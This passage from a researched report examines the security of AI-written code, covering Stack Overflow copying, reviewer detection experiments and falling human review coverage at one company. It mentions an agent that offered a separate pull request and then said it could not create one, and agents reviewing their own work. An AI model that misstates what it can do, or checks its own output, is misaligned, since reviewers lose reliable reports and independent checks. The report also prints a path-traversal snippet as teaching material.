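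Developers in the two newer experiments overrated their code whether or not they had an assistant. Those without AI gave themselves 5.23 out of 7, but their programs had fewer than two of the five protections on average. Strict scoring may explain part of the mismatch, especially in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, where a program counted as insecure if it lacked any one of several protections. A developer who calls a program secure may mean only that it has no obvious vulnerability.

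### Whether confidence leads to less checking

In Perry and colleagues' experiment, participants who trusted the assistant less tended to write safer code, as did those who revised their prompts. Participants could rephrase a request or change the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's output is. On the encryption task, 70% of those who left the temperature alone gave insecure answers, compared with 20% of those who changed it. The shares were 81% and 50% on the file task, and 47% and 20% on the database task. Most of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had written.

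These comparisons do not show that trust made anyone careless or that changing a setting made the code safer. Participants chose how much effort to put into their prompts. A skilled programmer may be more skeptical of the assistant, more willing to experiment with its settings and better at security, without any one of these causing the others. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that people who are comfortable with programming tools might simply write more secure code.

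Some participants tested whether their code worked but not whether it was secure. One received working but insecure code for signing messages, added a missing line, wrote tests and submitted the code once it passed.

Developers who trust an assistant may also check its code. In Jost and colleagues' survey, 41 developers said they trusted Gemini's suggestions because they could verify them from their own knowledge or other sources. Another 24 said they checked because they did not trust it. By contrast, one user of the paid version wrote, "it is their paid version, so it must generate good code, right?" Jost and colleagues saw only the submitted programs, so they could not confirm how much anyone had checked.

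*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes interviews with 15 professional engineers and sessions in which researchers watched them code. It raises the possibility that assistants are changing developers' code review habits. But the engineers used assistants in every observed session, so the sessions can't show how much checking they would have done without one.

Mousavi and colleagues did compare developers with and without Copilot. Those with Copilot finished the connection task in 14 minutes on average, compared with 26 minutes for those without it, but their code was no more secure. They evidently did not spend the saved time fixing its security problems. They may have trusted Copilot, lacked the knowledge to look further, or wanted to move on to the next task. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same assistant, telling a random half that its code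 had passed a security audit, and recording how thoroughly each group checked the code, but none of these experiments did so.

Asking an assistant to check its own code helps in some cases. Only two of Mousavi and colleagues' 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked for a security review and was advised to store credentials safely, but finished the task without doing so. The researchers later added a request to review and improve the code to 38 saved conversations. Copilot corrected the encryption standard in 13 of 14 programs and added the missing check of the server's name in 42% of cases. This is stronger evidence than the pattern in Perry and colleagues' data that such requests help, because the researchers made the same request in every conversation. On the Gmail task, however, Copilot did not mention three of the missing protections, so a developer who asked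 for that review could have had more reason to trust a program that was still insecure.

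## Code copied from Stack Overflow as an earlier case

Long before AI assistants, programmers were pasting in code they hadn't fully checked. Much of it came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website that opened in 2008. Someone posts a question, often with the code that isn't working, and other people reply with explanations and snippets (short pieces of code). Readers can comment on a post, revise it, and vote it up or down. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) report about 24 million questions and 35.8 million answers on the site.

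Stack Overflow asks readers to vote for answers they find useful. A programmer who pastes in a snippet can often see within a minute whether it solves the problem, but needs to know how attackers work to tell whether it is safe. An insecure answer that worked could therefore collect votes for years.

### A flaw that testing seemed to rule out

Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced the history of one such snippet. It is a small web server in JavaScript that should let visitors read the files in a single folder. Its core is roughly this:

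```javascript
const name = path.join(process.cwd(), url.parse(request.url).pathname);
response.end(fs.readFileSync(name));
```

The first line joins the server's folder to the path the visitor asked for, and the second sends back whatever file is there. A visitor can use double dots in the path, such as `/../../etc/passwd`, to reach files outside the folder, as in the file task in Perry and colleagues' experiment.

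The oldest copy Akhoundali and colleagues found dates from 2010, on a GitHub service for sharing snippets. Commenters warned in 2012 and 2014 that it was vulnerable, but another developer tested it and called it safe. In 2018 someone raised the problem again, and someone else again insisted that the code was fine. The researchers think the testers used a web browser or the command-line tool curl. Both normally remove the double dots from an address before sending it, so the attack would not have reached the server. An attacker can use a program that leaves the dots in. The snippet also spread to several programming courses and to Stack Overflow, where one page containing it has had more than 758,000 views.

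### More working code, less of it secure

*How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment, first published in 2016, that compared Stack Overflow with other sources of help. The researchers gave 54 Android programmers, most of them students, four tasks with 20 to 30 minutes for each. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, a third only two books, and the fourth any source. Each task had at least one secure and one insecure solution, and the instructions did not mention security.

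| Permitted source | Tasks solved | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 40% | 86% (18 of 21) |
| Two books | 66% | 73% (27 of 37) |
| Any source | 52% | 66% (19 of 29) |
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 51% (18 of 35) |

The 52% follows from the sizes of the groups. Stack Overflow users solved significantly more tasks than documentation users, but significantly less of their working code was secure. Each group produced 18 solutions that worked and were secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that worked but were insecure, compared with 3 in the documentation group. The net effect of Stack Overflow was to turn failed attempts, which a programmer notices, into working but insecure programs.

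Participants who could use any source all opened the official documentation, but as time ran out they often pasted in a snippet from Stack Overflow. Their security score did not differ significantly from the Stack Overflow group's. The 14 professionals solved more tasks than the other participants, but their code was about as secure. Because each group had only about 13 people and the time limits were tight, the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary work.

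### One shortcut in 180,000 apps

One of Acar and colleagues' tasks was to connect an app to a server whose certificate, the file that proves a server's identity, had the wrong name. The quickest way to stop the error message is to accept every certificate. The app then works, but an attacker can impersonate the server, as with the programs in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment.

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues found the same shortcut in released software. For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), they collected 3,834 security-related snippets from Stack Overflow's Android posts. Reviewers labeled about a third of them by hand, and a program trained on those labels marked 1,161 of the full set as insecure. The researchers then searched for the snippets in 1,305,820 free Android apps, using a method that recognizes copied code even if its variables have different names.

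Of the apps studied, 196,403 (15%) contained at least one insecure snippet. A single snippet that switches off certificate checks was in 180,388 of them. The other insecure snippets were in 43,941 apps, about 3%, so the 15% mostly reflects how common the certificate snippet was.

Matching code does not prove that app developers copied from Stack Overflow. Far more apps matched a snippet from a question (198,347) than one from an answer (40,786), and people who post code in a question already have that code. Fischer and colleagues concede that the code on Stack Overflow and in the apps could have come from a third website, though they consider Stack Overflow the likely source.

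Public warnings did not keep people from using the code. Commenters had warned about the certificate snippet, and snippets with warnings appeared in the apps more often than snippets without them. Insecure answers with a warning had an average score of 15.5 votes, compared with 6.2 for those without one. The warnings may not have encouraged copying, since popular snippets probably attract both more copying and more comments.

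### Copies that nobody updated

When someone corrects a post on Stack Overflow, the copies in other people's programs don't change. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (2019) traced vulnerable snippets to 287 files on GitHub. Developers had fixed the flaw in 34 of the files, and the other 253 were still vulnerable.

Jallow, Schilling and colleagues looked for outdated copies on a larger scale in *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software Security* (2024), comparing 1.5 million snippets with the code of 11,479 popular GitHub projects. Koltermann (2024) reports in *Outdated code snippets from Stack Overflow jeopardise software security* that the team found that security updates to a snippet often never reach the software that uses it. A developer who pastes in a snippet gets no notice when the original changes.

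### ChatGPT and Stack Overflow on the same questions

Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, compared code from Stack Overflow and ChatGPT directly. They gave the text of security-related Java questions from Stack Overflow to gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, a 2023 model from the ChatGPT family. After dropping code that did not compile, they scanned the remaining 108 pairs of snippets with CodeQL.

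CodeQL reported 302 vulnerabilities in the Stack Overflow snippets and 248 in ChatGPT's, about 18% fewer. One sentence in the paper's conclusion gives ChatGPT the higher total, which contradicts the paper's tables. Slightly more of ChatGPT's snippets had at least one vulnerability (87 against 83), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The average number of vulnerabilities per snippet did not differ significantly either. ChatGPT wrote passwords or keys into the code more often (36 cases against 20), while only the Stack Overflow snippets mishandled the starting values of random number generators (16 cases).

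So a developer who switched from Stack Overflow to ChatGPT in 2023 had about the same chance of getting a flawed snippet, at least for security questions like these. The rates are high partly because Hamer and colleagues chose such questions. The Stack Overflow answers also came from a collection that ended in 2017, so some of their outdated encryption may have been more acceptable at the time.

The model is now obsolete, and newer studies have compared AI-written code with other human code or with none. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (September 2026) compares Claude with human-written code on 600 tasks. Scanners found a vulnerability in 30.2% of Claude's solutions and 22.7% of the human ones. In Java, the language Hamer and colleagues used, the rates were 16.0% and 12.5%, which is not a significant difference. Claude was clearly worse in Python, at 28.0% against 15.5%. The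 tasks were chosen from those on which earlier models had done badly. Claude's results were not used to choose them, but it often made the same kinds of mistake, so the comparison probably still favors the human code. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (May 2026) tested seven AI tools and found serious problems in all of them, but did not determine whether they are better or worse than what programmers did before.

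### What changes when a model writes the code

In both cases a programmer accepts code because it runs, and developers in the experiments with AI assistants also overrated its security.

Flawed snippets from Stack Overflow are easier to find and fix than flawed AI-written code because the copies resemble each other. Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for the telltale function names, filtered the results with static analysis, then ran each remaining project and attacked it. They proved 1,756 of 40,546 projects exploitable, and GPT-4 wrote patches for most of those. An agent that writes a file server for one project may name and arrange everything differently, or spread the flaw over three files, so a search for known text would miss it.

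The flaws in AI-generated code vary less than its text. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (July 2026) gave three models identical requests for small automation scripts, and only three of the vulnerabilities it found were unique to one model. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (February 2026) found that models repeat insecure patterns across different kinds of application, and that nearly half of the vulnerabilities from one model, Composer, recurred when the request was reworded. Both defenders and attackers could use these patterns to decide where to look for vulnerabilities.

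Chatbots may have learned some of their habits from the old snippets. Akhoundali and colleagues asked several chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and Microsoft's Copilot, for a simple file server, and 76 of the 80 programs had the flaw from 2010. When the researchers asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 still had the flaw. These chatbots are old, and the experiment could not show which source they had learned from. But correcting a web page does not change a model that has already trained on it. The developer can train a better model, which improves future code but does not fix existing programs.

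A chatbot's answer also comes without other readers' comments, which had some value on Stack Overflow even if many people ignored them. *SOSecure* (2025) gives a model relevant Stack Overflow discussions when it writes code, and reports significantly fewer vulnerabilities as a result.

### Whether the earlier problem was contained

Programmers copied insecure code for years and software kept working, which may be reassuring. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018) supports that view. It compared 100 outdated snippets with about 130,000 GitHub projects and found 47 outdated copies, 12 of them with bugs, and the developers may have taken those from somewhere else. In response to the research, Stack Overflow's community manager told The Register (*Java security plagued by crappy docs, complex APIs, bad advice*, 2017) that programmers should read the other answers and any warnings before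 using a solution. The site later published advice on avoiding the eight most common security weaknesses that researchers had found in its snippets.

There is much weaker evidence that anyone cleaned up the flawed code. Akhoundali and colleagues sent full details of the file-server flaw to 464 projects, and 63 fixed it. The fix rate was higher among the 31 most popular projects, 13 of which fixed the flaw. A few maintainers of other projects replied that they used the code only for development or testing. Corrections on Stack Overflow itself were also unreliable. *Does Collaborative Editing Help Mitigate Security Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Shared IoT Code Examples?* (2022) examined 115 vulnerable snippets that users had revised and found that 9 had improved and 31 had gotten worse. Jallow and Bugiel repeated an earlier study of C and C++ snippets with newer data and found that the share with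 vulnerabilities had risen.

These studies counted flawed code, not attacks, so they don't show how much harm the copying did. If the harm was small, the shortness of the snippets is a more likely reason than the corrections. A snippet was usually a few lines that the programmer had to fit into a mostly human-written program. By contrast, agents had written nearly all the code in the applications that Deng and colleagues audited.

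## Experiments on how well reviewers find defects

A code reviewer can go wrong by approving a defective change or by objecting to a sound one. Two numbers measure these mistakes:

detection rate = defective changes flagged ÷ all defective changes

false-alarm rate = sound changes flagged ÷ all sound changes

Suppose a team has 100 changes, 20 of them defective. Ana flags 14 of the defective changes and 8 of the 80 sound ones, so her detection rate is 70% and her false-alarm rate is 10%. Ben flags all 100, so both of his rates are 100% and his reviews don't help the team tell defective changes from sound ones. He would still look better than Ana if the team compared only their detection rates.

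How much the team can trust Ana's warnings also depends on how common defects are. In this batch, 14 of her 22 warnings (64%) are right. But in the earlier example where a team discarded every change that failed its tests, only 2.4% of the accepted changes were defective. If Ana reviewed 1,000 changes like those with the same skill, she would flag about 17 of the 24 defective ones and 98 of the 976 sound ones, so about 85% of her warnings would be wrong.

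To measure detection, researchers need to know where the defects are, so they plant some or use code whose defects were discovered later. False alarms are harder to measure, because code that seems sound may contain a real defect. Most of the figures below are detection rates.

### Vulnerabilities that human reviewers miss

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of new Java code for managing employees' vacations. Each person got one of two versions. One was open to SQL injection, a well-known attack that hides database commands in ordinary input. The other didn't check the range of a quantity, so a user could gain by entering a negative number, similar to the refund trick in the bill-sharing app. After the review, the researchers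 told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and let them look again.

| Planted flaw | Found in the ordinary review | Found only after the warning | Missed both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 reviewers) | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked quantity (66 reviewers) | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

Both flaws come from trusting what a user enters, but many reviewers recognized SQL injection on sight. To spot the unchecked quantity, they had to imagine the attack themselves. Both versions also had an ordinary bug that appeared only in a rare case, and 76 of the 146 reviewers (52%) found it. Eight people who missed the unchecked quantity even after the warning said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability.

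A second experiment shows how much the defects reviewers find depend on what they are looking for. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 people a 160-line Java change for registering users of a website, and told them to assume that it passed all its tests. The code had two vulnerabilities. When a database error occurred, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

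Of the 33 people who got no special instructions, one found the log flaw and seven found the use of MD5. Of the 41 whom the researchers asked to focus on security, 19 found the log flaw and 25 found the use of MD5. Adding a security checklist made no significant difference, even when it had only seven items and all of them applied to the change. The one person who noticed the log flaw unprompted worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this mistake.

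These participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code with little at stake, so they may have done worse than they would on their own projects. But the researchers also excluded people who had not taken the task seriously, which a company can't do with its reviewers. In ordinary reviews, detection ranged from 3% for the log flaw to 65% for SQL injection, so no single percentage can describe how well human reviewers find defects.

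The detection rates also don't show how often reviewers objected to sound code. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had previously merged, though some of those rejections may have been justified.

### The same code with an AI label

If reviewers are more careful with code that they know a model wrote, they might catch more of its defects. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to test whether reviewers are more careful with such code. Thirty-two software practitioners from 20 organizations each reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines. Some passages carried a label saying that an AI tool called CodeForgeAI had generated them, along with the request that had supposedly produced them.

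The tool did not exist, and Khojah and colleagues adapted all the code from versions of open-source projects that predated ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Some participants saw each passage with the label and others saw it without, so any difference in how they read it came from the label, not the code.

The eye tracker measured how long each person's gaze rested on a passage and how far it jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. On a 25-line passage, people spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer when it had the label. On a complicated six-line passage they spent about 5 seconds (33%) longer, and on short, simple passages the difference was negligible. The jumps stayed the same length, so Khojah and colleagues concluded that people took longer but did not review the code more thoroughly.

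Jump length is only an indirect sign of care. Someone who reads a passage twice in the same way spends more time on it without making shorter jumps, and may well catch more defects. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more bugs. The label was also highlighted on the screen, which may have drawn some of the extra attention. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers told participants they would not be scored on how many they found.

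### How many defects people find in AI-written code

The share of defects that reviewers catch in AI-written code is the most important number for judging whether human review can contain them, but there is very little direct evidence on it. A limited search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that measured it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a questionnaire study of reviewers published in October 2026, still lists controlled studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers' judgment as future work.

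The closest test is an older one from OpenAI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in Python code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, who typically had five years of Python experience, then reviewed the code. They spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code.

McAleese and colleagues compared these reviews with reviews by ordinary ChatGPT and by CriticGPT. They had trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticize code by rewarding it for criticism that people rated highly. Both models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors generally made fewer comments, and some did not know the programming libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues believe that better human reviewers could have beaten the models.

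One example is the file task from Perry and colleagues' experiment, where a program may open only files in `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code again used a `startswith` check. CriticGPT flagged that a folder with a similar name could pass the check, as `/safedir-private` would.

CriticGPT also invented many more problems than the contractors did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone, and raised fewer false or trivial objections than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted its comments but added their own less often.

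This experiment can't show whether AI-written code is harder to review than human-written code, because the contractors reviewed no human-written code. People planted the bugs, and McAleese and colleagues note that these differ from the mistakes models make naturally. The programs were also short, whereas a coding agent today may change many files at once.

### Why AI-written code might be harder to review

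In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), Diomidis Spinellis points out that a programmer who edits unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the edit will probably fail. A reviewer can approve an agent's change that already passes its tests without understanding it, and nothing will reveal that lack of understanding. People are also poor at noticing what they don't understand. In a psychology study that Spinellis cites, students thought they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than they did.

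Fluent style may make this worse. Spinellis argues that because a model produces what is likely to come next, its code looks plausible even when it is wrong. Research on other kinds of office work offers some support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study in which people given fluent AI help had a strong sense of understanding but learned the least. None of this research tests code reviewers. Researchers could test them by putting the same defect into a polished program and a clumsy one and counting how many reviewers find it in each.

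Another possible reason is that AI-written code has no human author for the reviewer to question, and the person who prompted the agent may not know why it chose a particular design. The interviews in Khojah and colleagues' experiment suggest that this can also make reviewers more suspicious. One game developer said that strangely complex code from a human probably had a reason behind it, but that the same code from an AI immediately stood out as odd. Fourteen of the 32 participants used the request printed in the label to work out what the code was for. Some also admitted to reviewing the work of familiar or senior colleagues less thoroughly. These are participants' own accounts of how they review, and they don't show how many defects reviewers catch.

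The third explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes two errors it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when a reviewer accepts an AI tool's unnecessary fix. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it.

Researchers have documented this bias in fields such as aviation and medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. Khojah and colleagues found that people looked longer at code when they thought an AI had written it, which is some evidence against a simple version of this bias in code review. But those participants knew someone was recording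 their eye movements, and reviewers with a long queue may behave differently.

### AI reviewers on known defects

Models have improved a lot at finding defects since CriticGPT. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects. Each change had introduced a bug that people later fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and people found the rest afterwards. The AI reviewers could explore the project as it stood at the time, and did not know that the change contained a bug.

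Claude Opus 5 named the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Opus 5's rate was 79.6% when a human reviewer had caught the bug and 64.2% when human review had missed it. Much of the gain over Opus 4.6 probably comes from longer reviews, since Opus 5 raised about six issues per change and Opus 4.6 raised about two. When only the top comment in each review is counted, Opus 4.6 found about 36% of the bugs and Opus 5 about 42%.

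The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that they could not spot from the edited lines alone. Their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two of a large company's private code repositories, compared with the open-source projects. Only 23% of the bugs in the company's code were visible in the edited lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, but Yang and colleagues estimate that this explains only about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the open-source fixes during training, which could not have happened with the company's code.

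An AI reviewer can miss a bug every time if it doesn't know enough about the code's subject. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments on functions that each had one planted bug. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the reviewer had to know about the function's subject. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five AI reviews of it, the model objected to an assumption about sorting but declared the function correct. Each experiment used only five functions, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

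Yang and colleagues did not select changes for AI authorship, but *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* looks at code from real conversations between developers and ChatGPT. Scanners and manual checks found 56 vulnerabilities in its 2,315 snippets of C, C++ and C#. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 detected 46 of them, Claude Opus 4.1 detected 45 and GPT-5 detected 44, or about 80% each. A year earlier, GPT-4o had detected about half. These rates exclude vulnerabilities that the scanners missed, and Blain and Noiseux's results suggest there may be many.

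### What the extra comments cost

Yang and colleagues' benchmark measures how often a reviewer finds a known bug, but not how often it raises false alarms. Each change had one known bug, so at most one of the six or so issues that Opus 5 raised could be that bug. The others could have been real defects that nobody had recorded, minor complaints or false alarms.

Other studies suggest that a large share of AI review comments, at least from older models, are of little use. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests and repeated only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested. It raised many other issues, about 40% of which the researchers considered meaningful. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers at a company closed 26.2% of an AI tool's comments without acting on them.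 Developers can dismiss a correct comment or follow a bad one, so this figure isn't a false-alarm rate.

Models can also report vulnerabilities in harmless code. One snippet from the ChatGPT conversations was a single line that wrote a message to an error log. It had no real security problem, but the models reported several possible vulnerabilities. Developers who see enough false warnings may start to ignore the correct ones too.

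### Reviewing with an AI tool's comments

Combining human and AI reviewers should help if they miss different defects. Suppose a person finds 50% of the defects and a tool finds 60%. If their misses are unrelated, 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the defects escape both, so together they find 80%. But if the person checks only the places where the tool has commented, together they can't find more than 60%.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) compared how developers review code with and without comments attributed to AI. They planted problems ranging from duplicated code to faulty logic in small Java and Python programs, and 29 developers carried out 72 reviews. A third of the reviews had no AI help, and another third started from comments by GPT-4. For the rest, the researchers wrote comments identifying every planted problem and told the developers that an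 AI tool had produced them.

Developers who received comments mostly looked at the lines that the comments mentioned, while those who worked unaided differed widely in where they found problems. GPT-4's help increased the number of minor problems that developers reported, but not the number of serious ones. Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points in their final reviews, which may be due to automation bias or because GPT-4 was usually right.

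Even the complete list of problems didn't save time, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They weren't more confident in their reviews either. With only 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in finding serious problems. The model is old, and a reviewer who follows a better one would miss fewer defects. But the habit of focusing on the code the tool flags may matter more as models improve, if reviewers come to expect the tool to have found everything. One developer in *Automated Code Review In Practice* worried that reviewers would assume this.

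This complicates Yang and colleagues' estimate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. The 50% reflects their choice to take half of the bugs from those that reviewers had caught. Their data contained roughly equal numbers of caught and missed bugs, but those numbers depend on how they searched and filtered the projects' histories, and they exclude bugs that nobody has found yet. The 82.1% comes from adding the 64.2% of missed bugs that Opus 5 detected to all the bugs that people had caught. It assumes that reviewers who see AI comments would still find every bug they had found without them.

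Reviewers can protect that independence by writing down their own findings before they see the tool's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on AI advice in other tasks when they decide first. A software team could test this by showing half its reviewers the AI comments at the start and the other half only at the end, then counting the planted defects each group finds and the sound changes it rejects.

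## What happens to code review when output grows

Reviewers can catch defects only in the changes they are asked to read. The experiments on reviewers measured what people found in code they were given, but a company also has to decide how many of its changes a person will read. If agents' output grows faster than the number of reviewers, the company can let changes wait, ask each reviewer to read more, or merge some changes that nobody has read.

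### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what followed. The company supplied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

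By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and about 90% of the company's pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its level in the first four months of 2025, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

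The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals, in which a person approves a change without commenting, stayed at about half of all changes. The last column of this table applies the 3.1-fold growth to those shares, assuming the starting shares held in early 2025.

| Human review | Share at the start | Share in April 2026 | If 100 changes became 310 |
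|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 became about 65 |
| Silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% | 50 became about 150 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 became about 99 |

By this estimate, reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no other person reviewed rose ninefold. Over the same period, the share of changes that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

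The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for close reading, but the added changes may also have needed fewer comments. A reviewer can also read a change carefully, find nothing wrong, and approve it without comment.

The company did not get faster at close review. Among merged changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The same measure for all merged changes peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more of them were merged without a written human comment. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

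He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favorable case for AI. It had many new repositories and did not limit spending on AI tools. Output would probably grow less at a typical company, which would put less pressure on its reviewers.

### An example of missed defects

The number of defects that get past human review depends on three things:

missed defects = defective changes × (1 − share reviewed × detection rate)

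He and colleagues measured the share of changes reviewed, but not how many changes were defective or how many defects reviewers caught, so this example assumes both. Suppose the company had 50 defective changes over some period before the surge, and reviewers catch 40% of the defects in the changes they read. With 89% of changes reviewed, they would read about 44 of the 50 and catch 18, leaving 32 uncaught.

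If the proportion of defective changes stays the same, 3.1 times the volume contains 155 defective changes. At 68% coverage, people read about 105 of them and catch 42, so 113 of the 155 get through.

Most of this increase comes from volume. If the company had kept human review at 89%, about 100 defective changes would still have gotten through. The drop in coverage adds the other 13. Rushed reviewers might also catch fewer defects. At a detection rate of 30%, 123 defective changes would get through after the surge.

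These figures leave out the automated reviewers. Suppose they catch a fixed share of the defects that people miss, in whichever changes they review, and that developers fix every defect caught. A catch rate of about 17% would keep the percentage of defects that escape both kinds of review where it was before, but it would take a rate of about 91% to keep the number of escaped defects from rising. A tool with a modest catch rate could therefore hold the company's defect rate steady while the number of hidden defects in its software grew about threefold.

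### Reverts and follow-up fixes

The company's records do not show a drop in quality. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests as human review declined. They also did not become a larger share of developers' work when those developers started using AI. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026, AI use had multiplied reverts per developer by 1.4 and total pull requests per developer by 1.8.

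In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. These developers were busier in general, and after further adjustment the difference between fixes and features was too small to distinguish from chance. The result was similar over two weeks.

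This is evidence against the fear that less human review quickly leads to broken software. If human reviewers had been catching many faults that become obvious within days, and nothing had replaced their reviews, reverts should have become more common. Perhaps automated reviewers and tests caught the faults instead. The company may have been skipping human review mostly on simple changes, or its reviewers may not have been catching many such faults before. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

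Like Google's rollback figure, both measures miss any defect that nobody has noticed. The follow-up measure also misses bugs fixed by a different developer, in another repository, or more than two weeks later. Neither measure covers outages or code that has become harder to change. Developers may also have given AI the safer tasks, which would make its changes look better in the follow-up comparison. Even if the share of changes that are reverted stays the same, 3.1 times the volume brings 3.1 times as many reverts.

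By the same estimates, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, which could point the other way. He and colleagues had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether developers were clearing old defects or repairing new ones. They identified bug fixes mainly from titles and branch names, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do, so some of the increase may be because fixes became easier to recognize. They conclude that their data show no sign of a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out other harms.

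### What developers do with automated reviews

Automated review can make up for lost human review only if somebody acts on what it finds. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025, each attached to a particular block of changed code. AI reviewers started 56% of the conversations, and about 86% of those ended without a reply.

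A developer can follow a comment without answering it, so Zhong and colleagues also tracked suggestions that contained replacement code. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of the 25,673 from human reviewers. Each group therefore contributed about 14,500 adopted suggestions, but developers had more than three times as many AI suggestions to sort through.

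Some of the suggestions that developers did not adopt were still useful. In a sample of 383 such suggestions from AI reviewers, 28.7% were wrong and 16.4% were unnecessary, but in 24.0% of cases the developer fixed the problem in a different way. The data also end before the release of Claude Opus 5, which found many more known bugs than earlier models in Yang and colleagues' benchmark.

AI and human reviewers also wrote different kinds of comments. More than 95% of the AI comments pointed out defects or proposed improvements. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments asked what the code was for or why its author had chosen that approach. A reviewer of the bill-sharing app might discover the refund trick by asking why refunds are negative. A company that replaces human review with automated review probably gets fewer of these questions.

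People's conversations about AI-written code were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code. In one, an agent offered to move some edits into a separate pull request, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it could not create one. He et al. also found that AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same developer, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

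Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code. In 94% of them, the agent reviewed its own work, which may carry the same risk as writing its own tests. The study identified agents by account name, so it counted AI-written comments posted from a person's account as human.

### Review in open-source AI projects

Human review did not decline everywhere. Bodkin and colleagues, who base their proposal for comprehension audits partly on such data, measured review in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026. In both periods, someone other than the author reviewed roughly 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use.

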